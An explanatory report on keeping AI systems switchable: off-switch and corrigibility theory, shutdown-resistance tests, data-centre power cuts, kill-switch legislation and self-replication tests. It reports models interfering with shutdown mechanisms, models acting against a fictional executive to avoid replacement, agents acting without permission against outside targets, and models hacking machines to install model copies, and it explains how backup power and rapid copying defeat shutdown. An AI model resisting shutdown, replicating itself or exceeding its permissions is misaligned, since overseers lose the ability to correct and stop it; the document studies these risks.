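Letting her decide is best because her decision gives the robot information it lacks. The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If she never errs, she turns every loss into a zero and leaves every gain unchanged, so deferring to her can't lower the average. It raises the average whenever the robot thinks both a gain and a loss are possible.

People make mistakes, so suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. The robot then gets the +10 with probability 0.6 × (1 − p) and the −10 with probability 0.4 × p, so the expected value of deferring is 6 − 6p − 4p = 6 − 10p. Only when p is below 0.4 is this more than the 2 the robot expects from acting without deferring.

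That limit of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. With equal gains and losses, a robot that leans towards acting should defer exactly when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it were 95% sure that the action was good, it would expect 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10p from deferring, so it would bypass her if her error rate, p, were above 5%.

If the robot is certain of the action's worth, it gains nothing by deferring. When it is sure the action is worth +10, acting gives 10, while deferring gives 10 − 10p, where p is the chance that the person switches it off. This is worrying because a robot can be certain but wrong, which is when people most need the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more elaborate version of the game. In that version, if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave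 the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a person who rarely errs about important things but often errs about trivial ones. They modeled the robot's belief about an action's worth as a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from deferring is σ²r − |μ|c, where r measures how sharply the person becomes more willing to allow an action as its worth increases, and c is the chance that she will overrule the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is less certain of the action's worth, and less reason when the person overrules it regardless of that worth.

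Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Designers also can't make a robot safe by making it as uncertain as possible, because it would then do little of value on its own. The researchers found that this loss of value grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

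In the game, the robot can learn what the action is worth only from the person's decision, a limitation the paper acknowledges. If the robot could instead block the switch, find out for itself, and then act only if the action was good, that would be worth 6, the same as asking someone who never errs. Asking someone who errs one time in ten is worth only 5, so the robot would then have a reason to block the switch first.

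A more basic problem is that the robot in the game already tries to do what is best for the person. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have been trying to pass a test. An agent with that goal gains nothing from learning more about what people want, unless this helps it pass. The game therefore shows what developers should make a system aim for, but not how to train it to do so.

### Why indifference is hard to build

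Another approach is to keep the machine's goal but make it not care whether anybody switches it off. Nate Soares and colleagues examined this in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible machine, in their sense, lets its programmers change it or turn it off, does not deceive them, tends to repair its broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control as it develops.

Suppose a machine expects 10 points if it keeps running and 3 if someone switches it off. Being switched off would lose it 7 points, so it has a reason to prevent that. The designers could remove the reason by awarding it 7 extra points for being off. But a larger bonus would give the machine a reason to switch itself off, and a smaller one would still leave it a reason to block the switch. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares and colleagues found that at best they could make the machine indifferent between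 disabling its switch and switching itself off. An indifferent machine also has no reason to keep the switch working, so if the switch broke, its goal would not lead it to repair the switch or tell anyone.

Elliott Thornley, who challenged the coherence theorems, proved a more general result in 2024, which Thorstad sets out. A machine that has any preference between running and being off has a reason to tamper with its shutdown button. Suppose people will press the button with probability 0.5 if the machine leaves it alone. The machine can lower this probability to 0.1 by interfering, or raise it to 0.9 by trying to press the button itself. If running is worth 10 to the machine and being off is worth 3, interfering gives an average of 9.3, leaving the button alone gives 6.5 and trying to press it gives 3.7, so the machine interferes. If being off is worth 12 instead, the averages are 10.2,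 11 and 11.8, so the machine tries to press the button.

Thornley's proof uses six assumptions. Five require the machine to choose in an orderly way. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C, and it must plan ahead by predicting its own later choices. The sixth is that the machine cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself.

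Thorstad disputes the sixth assumption with the example of his dog, which wants to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks but drops them when told to. A machine could likewise prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop when somebody asks. It could also learn from the request, as in the off-switch game, because people who urgently want a machine to stop have probably seen something wrong. So Thornley's theorem doesn't make resistance inevitable. But the dog obeys because people bred and trained dogs to care what their owners want, and developers can't yet tell from a model's weights whether their training has done the same.

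Thornley's own remedy is to give machines preferences with gaps, like those of the person who can't choose between jobs in Paris and Rome. If a machine were exactly indifferent between two options, one extra point for either would make it prefer that one, but a gap remains after small changes. The machine would have preferences between two lives of the same length but none between a longer and a shorter life, so it would have no reason to give anything up for more time.

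Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried this in 2026, as Thorstad describes, with small agents that collect coins on a grid and can step on a button to delay the end of the game. The researchers rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for having short and long games about equally often. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this is very wasteful. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers a hundred, such an agent still chooses the short game half the time, and averages about 50 coins instead of 100. A cleaning robot trained this way might recharge its battery only half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. The loss occurs only when the machine itself must act to keep running, so owners could avoid much of it by having a person plug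 the robot in. That would also keep the machine dependent on people for power.

### Learning from interruptions

A machine that learns from experience could also come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. Suppose a cleaning robot gets points for the dirt it collects, and its owner stops it whenever it cleans near the stairs. If the robot only tracks how many points it usually gets in each place, it will record few near the stairs, and it may start to avoid that area or its owner.

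Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that some learning methods don't have this problem. The methods are "off-policy", meaning they can learn the value of one way of behaving while the machine follows another. They estimate each action's value as if the best available actions followed it, whatever actually happens next. So when the owner carries the robot away from the landing, the robot doesn't count the lost points against the landing. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such a machine learns the same best behaviour as it would without interruptions, provided they are not too frequent.

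This result concerns what a machine learns from being interrupted, and it doesn't cover a machine that predicts an interruption would lower its score. A language model may also read about shutdown long before anyone tries to shut it down.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) considered a machine that never had a chance to shut down during training. They assumed that it was equally likely to learn any of the many rules for awarding points that fit what it did in training. If the machine can then either shut down for good or go to one of nine situations that it can keep returning to, shutting down is best under no more than about one rule in ten. This is because, for any such rule, swapping the points for "off" with those for each of the nine situations in turn gives nine other rules under which staying on is better. The share falls as the number of other situations grows.

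Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these rules are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal doesn't have to learn it again the first time they see an unattended albino snake, and trained models also apply what they have learned to new cases. He is right that training constrains behaviour far more than this calculation allows. But CoinRun shows that a system can apply a lesson to new cases and still have learned the wrong lesson. If every training task rewarded finishing and none rewarded stopping when asked, a model could learn to treat a shutdown as one more obstacle.

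### What the shutdown tests measured

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some of the thirteen language models tested interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to. The tests included more than 100,000 trials. All three authors work at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them.

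The tests gave each model a series of maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* described the results as a possible "survival drive" and reported that the models resisted shutdown more often when they learned that they would "never run again".

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) proposed a simpler explanation. They and their colleagues at Google DeepMind built a similar test, and suspected that the model couldn't tell whether to prioritize the instruction to solve the problems or the one to accept the shutdown. To check this, they changed the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 trials of each version.

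| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trials in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The first figure makes resistance look more common than it was, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early. The last two rows are the best evidence against a survival drive. A model that valued its survival should have resisted most when it faced permanent replacement, and should have resisted after the task as well as during it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these versions, over 500 trials each.

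In its written reasoning, Gemini also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It did so in a third of the trials where it failed to comply when it had not been warned, and in 89% of the much smaller number of failures when it had. One of the researchers compared its situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player may well assume that getting round the voice is the real challenge.

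Clear instructions worked less well in some tests. Thorstad gives figures for the three most capable models that Schlatter and colleagues tested: o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, they resisted it in 88 to 95% of trials. With one, o3 resisted in 2% of trials, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72%. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials when told that the instruction took priority over everything else. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, which ambiguity alone doesn't explain very well. The models also don't seem to have resisted because the problems were too easy to take seriously, since harder problems made almost no difference.

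Palisade's researchers have not defended the view that models resist shutdown in order to survive. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade and helped write the 2026 paper, attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* similarly argues that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. Ladish and Nanda now largely agree about the cause, but people still disagree about how much it matters.

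One reader of the DeepMind article argued that zeal for a task was what people had been worried about all along. If a model concludes in each new task that a shutdown would get in the way, the reader said, the result is much the same as if it permanently wanted to survive. One of the researchers replied that the difference matters a great deal. If a model's goal comes from its instructions, people can also instruct it to put shutdown first, but instructions might not override a goal that it carries from one task to the next.

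The reader is right about the theory, since the only goal of Russell's robot was to fetch coffee. The researcher is right that the remedy works, at least for these models in this test, but someone has to foresee the conflict and write the instruction. Even if a model never fails in 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which could mean 3,000 failures for a company that interrupted its agents a million times.

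Readers raised another result that is hard to explain by zeal for a task. In a test by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, most models acted against a fictional executive to prevent their replacement, even though nobody had given them an explicit goal and their successor would have had the same aims. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be bad for it, or doubted what they had read about the successor. Anthropic suspected a mix of desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning and suspicion that the situation was a test.

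Thorstad thinks none of this gives much reason to believe future systems would resist shutdown when the stakes were catastrophic. Schlatter and colleagues used one kind of task, in which continuing harmed nobody, and when instructions were clear, most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. These are good reasons not to extrapolate from the percentages, but they don't show that models would behave better in more serious situations, which often involve longer tasks and less time to write careful instructions.

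Another reader suggested giving a model a goal through further training instead of through its instructions, and then trying to shut it down. The DeepMind researcher who replied expected stronger resistance in that case. If so, a clearer instruction might no longer be enough, and people would have to rely on a switch the model couldn't reach.

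## Could people cut the power to a data centre in time?

The simplest switch that a model can't reach is a circuit breaker that somebody has to open by hand. Staff inside a data centre can stop its computers this way within minutes, but people outside would need much longer. In a white paper published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on 28 October 2026, Colgan and colleagues asked what the United States could do if it decided tomorrow that an AI system had escaped control and needed its electricity cut. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power quickly within the law.

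### Six steps, from monitoring to the grid

The white paper describes six steps people could take against such a system. They would turn to a later step only if the earlier ones had failed.

| Step | Who acts | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The developer and the company using the system | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the system from networks and cancel its accounts | The developer and the cloud company | Records of its accounts are incomplete |
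| Shut down the model | The developer | The model runs on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or doesn't answer, and a court order takes time |
| Force other companies to cut the network links | Telecoms companies, internet exchanges and the building's operator | Many private companies have to act, under legal powers that are untested or don't fit |
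| Disconnect the building from the grid | The utility, the grid operator and the government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the computers are abroad |

The later steps do more damage to bystanders, because disconnecting a building from the grid affects every computer in it, rather than the one system affected by cancelling an account. The later steps also depend on people who have nothing to do with the AI system. A utility's operators might first hear of it when an official calls to ask for the disconnection.

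Developers might fail to act because they worry about losing money or breaking a contract, or they might have licensed the model to someone else and be unable to stop it. People could also argue for too long about whether anyone had lost control.

### Why a moderate danger is the hard case

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that somebody can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs it on rented capacity in a colocation centre, a building where many companies keep their computers. Over several weeks, the system gets into the networks of a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments from them. The original developer can't stop it because the licence gives the developer no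 control over the firm's version or the computers it runs on.

Officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake, and nobody would black out a building to stop a system that was only a nuisance. Between these extremes, officials would have good reason to cut the power but would also expect to defend the decision in court.

This reasoning is convincing about the law but less so about the machinery. An official who ignored the law could get a utility to open its breakers, but the building's generators would still start. That official would also have to know which building to cut off and whom to call. So preparing for the moderate case would also help in the extreme one.

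According to the white paper, an order to cut the power could fail for five reasons, including the difficulty of finding the system's computers, backup power on the site, and several uncertainties about the law and which institution should act.

Finding the computers can be difficult even if everyone cooperates. A cloud customer usually chooses a region, such as northern Virginia, and the cloud company decides which building to use. An investigator who has only an internet address can often identify the company it belongs to, but needs that company's records to find the machine. The firm in the example could find its computers by checking its lease. Colgan and colleagues also accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can quickly restart elsewhere.

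### Switching off from the inside

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of human extinction, says in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping an AI system in a single building "could be trivially easy". Somebody could pull a plug, cut the power or block the internet connection.

People who know the building could cut the power in time, but they would have to choose the right switch. Opening only the main breaker would disconnect the data centre from the grid, but the batteries and generators would take over automatically and keep the computers running.

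Staff would normally begin by using software to stop the model's programs and shut down the servers, leaving the building's electricity on. If that didn't work, they could open the breakers between the batteries and the computers, which would cut off the grid, the batteries and the generators together. Each rack or row of servers usually has its own breakers, so staff could stop one customer's machines without affecting the others. A utility can disconnect only the whole building. Many computer rooms also have an emergency button, mainly for fires and electric shocks, that cuts power to the entire room.

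Staff might do better to unplug the network cables first and leave the machines on, because a power cut would erase the computers' memory before investigators could examine it.

None of these actions requires a new law, but people need to practise them. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted. Such an organisation might have all the necessary switches but still take hours to work out who is allowed to use them.

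OpenAI is trying to remove some of this delay. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it began work on "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Under this plan, another AI system monitors what the agents write as they reason. An automatic shutdown could be much faster than waking an engineer at night, but false alarms would stop useful work, so a company might be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

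### What backup power has already done

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent cases of backup power, probably the events of July 2024 and July 2026 in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) treats the 2024 event as a precedent for the 2026 one. PJM is the company that operates the grid in 13 states, including Virginia.

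In July 2024 a high-voltage line failed, and dozens of data centres switched to their own power at the same time. According to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026), about 60 of them, which had been drawing 1.5 gigawatts, ran on generators for hours. alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that puts the number at about 70. The report also describes a similar event in February 2025, when about 40 data centres disconnected from the grid after another line malfunctioned.

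The event of 22 July 2026 was much bigger. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports a loss of 3.8 GW, the largest of its kind in PJM's history. Equipment had failed on a transmission line owned by the utility Dominion Energy. A Dominion spokesperson quoted in *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (theenergynewsbeat) said that the utility had not disconnected anyone, and that the data centres' own control systems had moved them to backup power very briefly.

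In each of these events, the data centres disconnected themselves from the grid and could reconnect, so none was a test of a deliberate power cut. But the computers drew on the same batteries and generators they would use if a utility disconnected them, so the events are good evidence that a well-equipped site could keep running for at least some hours after a cut. The events don't show how long a site could last if officials also stopped its fuel deliveries.

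Because of this delay, it matters who receives the order. Suppose a court takes three days to order a shutdown, and the site has enough fuel to run for two more days. If the court sends the order to the utility, the computers stop after five days, or later if tankers keep arriving. If it sends the order to the data centre's operator, the operator can stop them within minutes, still on the third day. An order to the utility is worthwhile mainly when the operator won't obey, and it should then come with an order to the fuel suppliers to stop deliveries.

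Losing a big customer suddenly can also disturb the grid, because power stations are then producing more electricity than customers are using. When this happened in July 2026, lights flickered from Chicago to Boston and Miami, but operators stabilised the grid within minutes. Disconnecting a site the size of Colossus 2 would remove only about a quarter as much demand, and the operators could have some warning. Grid stability is therefore not a strong reason against disconnecting a single site, although it would be a reason for caution about disconnecting many at once.

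PJM is considering rules that would make data centres stay connected during brief faults. This would protect the grid, but data centres would still have their generators if somebody cut the power on purpose. Companies are also building more of their own supply. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its sites. It also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data centres may have to get up to 58% of their power from alternative sources to keep growing at the present rate without using more of the grid. Cutting them off from the grid may therefore become less effective over time.

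### What electricity law allows

American electricity law deals mainly with keeping the power on. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the law has no rules for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency, and doesn't account for the possibility that activity inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but it could come too late.

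Responsibility for electricity is also divided. Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, the federal regulator oversees wholesale sales and transmission, while the states mainly regulate supply to end users, according to Hogan Lovells, an international law firm. Data centres are end users, so an official in Washington who wanted to disconnect one in Virginia would need to approach the state regulator rather than the federal one.

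According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, section 202(c) of the act gives the US Department of Energy wide discretion in an emergency to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. An Energy Secretary might try to use this power to make a utility stop supplying a data centre.

But the section lists things the Secretary can require people to provide, such as connections, generation and delivery, and recent Secretaries have used it to keep equipment running. *The President and the Power Grid* describes an order of May 2025 that stopped a Michigan utility from retiring its J.H. Campbell power plant. Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* explains that another order, in May 2026, allowed PJM to make data centres run their backup generators as a last resort when the grid was close to rolling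 blackouts. A utility ordered to cut off a data centre would probably consult its lawyers first, and the customer would probably sue.

The white paper's summary says that officials could not act swiftly within the law. This is slightly too strong, because a bold reading of section 202(c) might succeed. But that reading is untested, and nobody should rely on it in an emergency. The subtitle's claim that officials "cannot count on" a fast shutdown is therefore easier to defend.

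Texas has come closest to giving officials a workable power to disconnect data centres. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that a law Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, disconnect data centres and other large users remotely when the grid is under extreme stress. Energy Central's *Texas law gives grid operator power to disconnect data centers during crisis* adds that the law covers only non-critical users of at least 75 megawatts, and that ERCOT can use it only when it already has to cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse. The Associated Press reports that the idea has since spread to the grid operator PJM and elsewhere, and that data centres and large technology companies have objected.

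The law would be little help against an AI system, because ERCOT could not lawfully use it when Texas had plenty of electricity. A separate part of the law offers payments to large users that can reduce their demand or switch to backup generators with 24 hours' notice, so the state could pay a data centre to keep running on its own generators. Still, Texas is developing equipment and procedures for remote disconnection, though for another purpose, and these are hard to create quickly. A legislature could extend the law to cover dangerous computer systems, which would be much easier than starting from nothing.

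### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government has already made a company switch off its most advanced models without cutting the electricity supply. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic under export controls to suspend access to Claude Mythos and Fable for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Mondaq, an online publisher of legal articles, officials feared that people could use Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in other computer systems. Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, and customers in Britain lost access without warning.

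The order worked because Anthropic could block access to its own models and chose to obey. In the white paper's example, the developer couldn't stop the firm's version even if it wanted to. The June order was also about the risk of people misusing the models, so it didn't test what would happen if a company lost control of one.

Blocking users does not stop a model, because a company can turn away every customer and still run the model on its own computers. OpenAI's agents were running on OpenAI's own computers when they attacked Hugging Face. An order about an uncontrolled system would have to require the computers to stop, and somebody would have to check that they had.

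The government used export law because it had nothing more suitable. Britain's Export Control Act 2002 has a similar limit. It is mainly meant to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country, and would not directly stop a British company from using a British system at home. The EU's AI Act goes further and lets authorities order a company to withdraw a high-risk AI system in some circumstances. But nobody knows how this would work in practice, especially if the system was running outside the EU.

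### Bills, orders and amendments

Lawmakers have proposed several versions of a "kill switch", a loose term for any means of stopping an AI system in an emergency. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

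The bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write the rules. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the department within 15 days. It could then order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

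The bill covers a system only if the computing to train it cost more than $100 million and, where an operator offers it to others, the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system that earned just $500 million a year would bring in about $1.4 million a day, so even the smaller fine would exceed its revenue. But a system that earned more than $7.3 billion a year would bring in over $20 million a day, and its owner could pay the highest fine and still have revenue left over.

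These limits leave out the case that most concerned Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm with a licensed model. The firm would probably earn far less than $500 million from the model, and the developer, which might qualify, would have no control over the firm's version. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

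Fifteen days is also a long time in an emergency. A company with a dangerous system would probably call the department sooner, but one that feared a shutdown order would have a reason to wait the full fifteen days. The white paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The criticism applies to the bill, which would make developers keep a switch but would not help officials find a building or deal with its generators.

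On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January. If that fails, the bill will lapse, but he can reintroduce it in a better position, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November and their party will control both chambers.

On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to pass a version of the AI Emergency Button Act through a fast-track procedure. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman from New Jersey, introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

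Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with bipartisan support, but warns that divided government makes any law uncertain. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and he could veto a bill. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

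In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down completely. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. But according to The Indian Express (2026), on 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that sets up a panel of experts to write an AI safety guide, and told the panel to consider a kill switch. The order doesn't require any company to build one. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably have to decide what to do with the panel's advice.

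A British MP wants to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that the government can order the shutdown of an AI system or of a data centre that runs one. The government would need reasonable grounds to believe that the technology was compromised and likely to cause either large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. The amendment was still a proposal when Mondaq described it in July 2026. It sets a clearer test than an export-control order does, and it would cover small firms' systems as well as large firms' systems. But somebody at the data centre would still have to carry out the shutdown.

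### Objections and replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that governments would abuse a kill switch. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls such power over information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if misused. People use chatbots to find information and write, so a government that could shut one down could also interfere with speech. Supporters of a similar "internet kill switch" gave it up after 2010, partly for this reason.

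The June order is a good reply to part of this objection. The government cut off two models with a letter, under a law that barely specifies when it should do so. According to Mondaq, American technology companies themselves want a law with objective criteria, because officials can use export controls for political ends. A narrow law could therefore give officials less freedom than they have now.

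The current bills may be too broad. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when doing so would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to consult other officials, but all of them are also in the executive branch. Congress could make an emergency order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it, which would limit abuse without delaying the first response.

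A shutdown would also hurt people who depend on the service. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy firm whose AI agent registers new clients, checks that they meet legal requirements and sends out contracts. The firm might manage without it for a few days, but not for months, and its contract would probably give it no compensation. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn of a much more serious dependence, in which AI is becoming essential to the basic operation of American critical infrastructure faster than people are learning to protect against the risks.

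Butler's professor made the same point about steam engines, which a country could not just let go cold. But the harm from a shutdown depends mostly on how well people have prepared. ITPro's experts advise companies to list the processes that rely on AI and to have another supplier or method ready for the important ones. Mondaq suggests using older models where they are good enough, since a government is less likely to order a company to turn them off. Slowing a system down, which the AI Kill Switch Act would also allow, could sometimes contain the danger while essential users found an alternative. A law requiring a switch would not solve the problem if too much depended on a system for people to shut it down.

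Security experts worry that attackers could take over the switch. Someone who controlled it could stop a hospital's or a bank's AI system at any time, and a secret way into the software might let them do more. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, claiming that the switch itself would cause the disaster.

This risk depends on the kind of switch. One that officials could operate from Washington over the internet would be fast, but it would also be an obvious target. Nobody can operate a manual breaker from another country, and a company could require two people to confirm an order before anyone touched it. This would take some minutes longer, but a court might need days. A law requiring companies to keep trained staff and working breakers on site would therefore create much less risk than one requiring a remote switch in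 every model.

Thierer also expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. This could happen, but the Kiteworks survey suggests that many organisations haven't yet reached even a low minimum. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that a kill switch would not by itself make AI secure but would give developers an emergency standard to meet.

Thierer also complains that an American law would burden American companies and leave Chinese ones alone. The burden seems small for a company that has spent more than $100 million on training a model, and such a company would presumably want to be able to stop its own system anyway. But he is right that the law's reach would be limited. The Department of Homeland Security could not order a Chinese company to stop its model, and no American utility could cut the power to a copy of an American model running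 in another country.

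## What could be done if the system were running in many places?

A power cut stops the computers in one building, but a model is a set of files that can move elsewhere. A model with 500 billion weights would take about seven minutes to cross a ten-gigabit link, which is ordinary for a data centre. Officials can't cut the power to a copy that nobody knows about, even if it is in the next street. A power cut also leaves the files on the disks, so a copy could start again when the power came back.

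### How fast people would have to remove the copies

If the number of running copies of a system doubled every seven days, people would have to remove more than about 9.4% of them each day to make the number fall. Without removals, the number grows by a factor of 2^(1/7), or about 1.104, each day. Removing a share r of the copies each day changes that factor to 1.104 × (1 − r), which is below 1 only if r is greater than 1 − 2^(−1/7), or about 0.094.

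| Share of copies removed each day | Copies left after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | About 19,500 |
| 5% | About 4,200 |
| 9.4% | About 1,000 |
| 15% | About 150 |
| 20% | About 24 |

Even if people removed 15% of the copies each day, they would need more than three months to get down to the last one. Closing a data centre that holds half the copies sets the system back by only a week, and destroying 99% of them in a single day sets it back by less than seven weeks.

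Slowing the copying makes removal easier. If the number of copies doubled every fourteen days, people would have to remove only about 4.8% a day, but if it doubled daily, they would have to remove more than half each day. A company that fixes its security holes or checks who is renting its chips therefore helps even if it never finds a copy.

The calculation treats all copies as equally easy to find, which is too optimistic. If 100 of the 1,000 copies were on machines that nobody checked, those 100 could grow back to 1,000 in a little over three weeks, however quickly people removed the rest.

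### What limits the copying

No system could keep doubling for long. At one doubling a week, a single copy becomes about 1,000 in ten weeks and about a million in twenty. If each copy needs a server with eight chips, rented for about $175,000 a year, then 1,000 copies cost $175 million a year and a million cost $175 billion. A million copies would need eight million chips. If those were H100s, they would have more than five times the computing power of Colossus 2. Money or machines would run out well before a large model reached a million copies. A small model that fits on one graphics processor could run on far more computers, but it would be less capable.

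A system that stole computing would not have to pay for it, but the owners might notice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a related problem on its own computers. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

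That hour is encouraging, but it doesn't include the time before anyone noticed the agents' activity, which AISI describes as sustained. AISI also has a security team watching its systems, whereas a small firm might take months to notice that one of its servers had been hijacked.

### What tests of self-replication have found

AISI has also measured some of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its tests, called RepliBench, include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI runs them in a sealed-off environment and simulates outside services where it can. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

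AISI still thought these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The models were also better at the early steps, getting money and computing, than at the later ones, installing a copy and keeping access to the computer. A model that could keep retrying would probably succeed eventually, unless its failures attracted attention. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being asked.

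In May 2026, Palisade Research published a test that combined several of these steps, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The researchers told models to break into computers with planted security flaws and start a working copy of a model there. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 19%. Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, had succeeded only about 5% of the time, according to The Decoder.

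The highest figure is for copying a different model. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. To copy itself, Claude would first have to steal its weights from Anthropic, which Palisade did not test. The Qwen models did copy themselves, which was possible because Alibaba publishes their weights for anyone to download.

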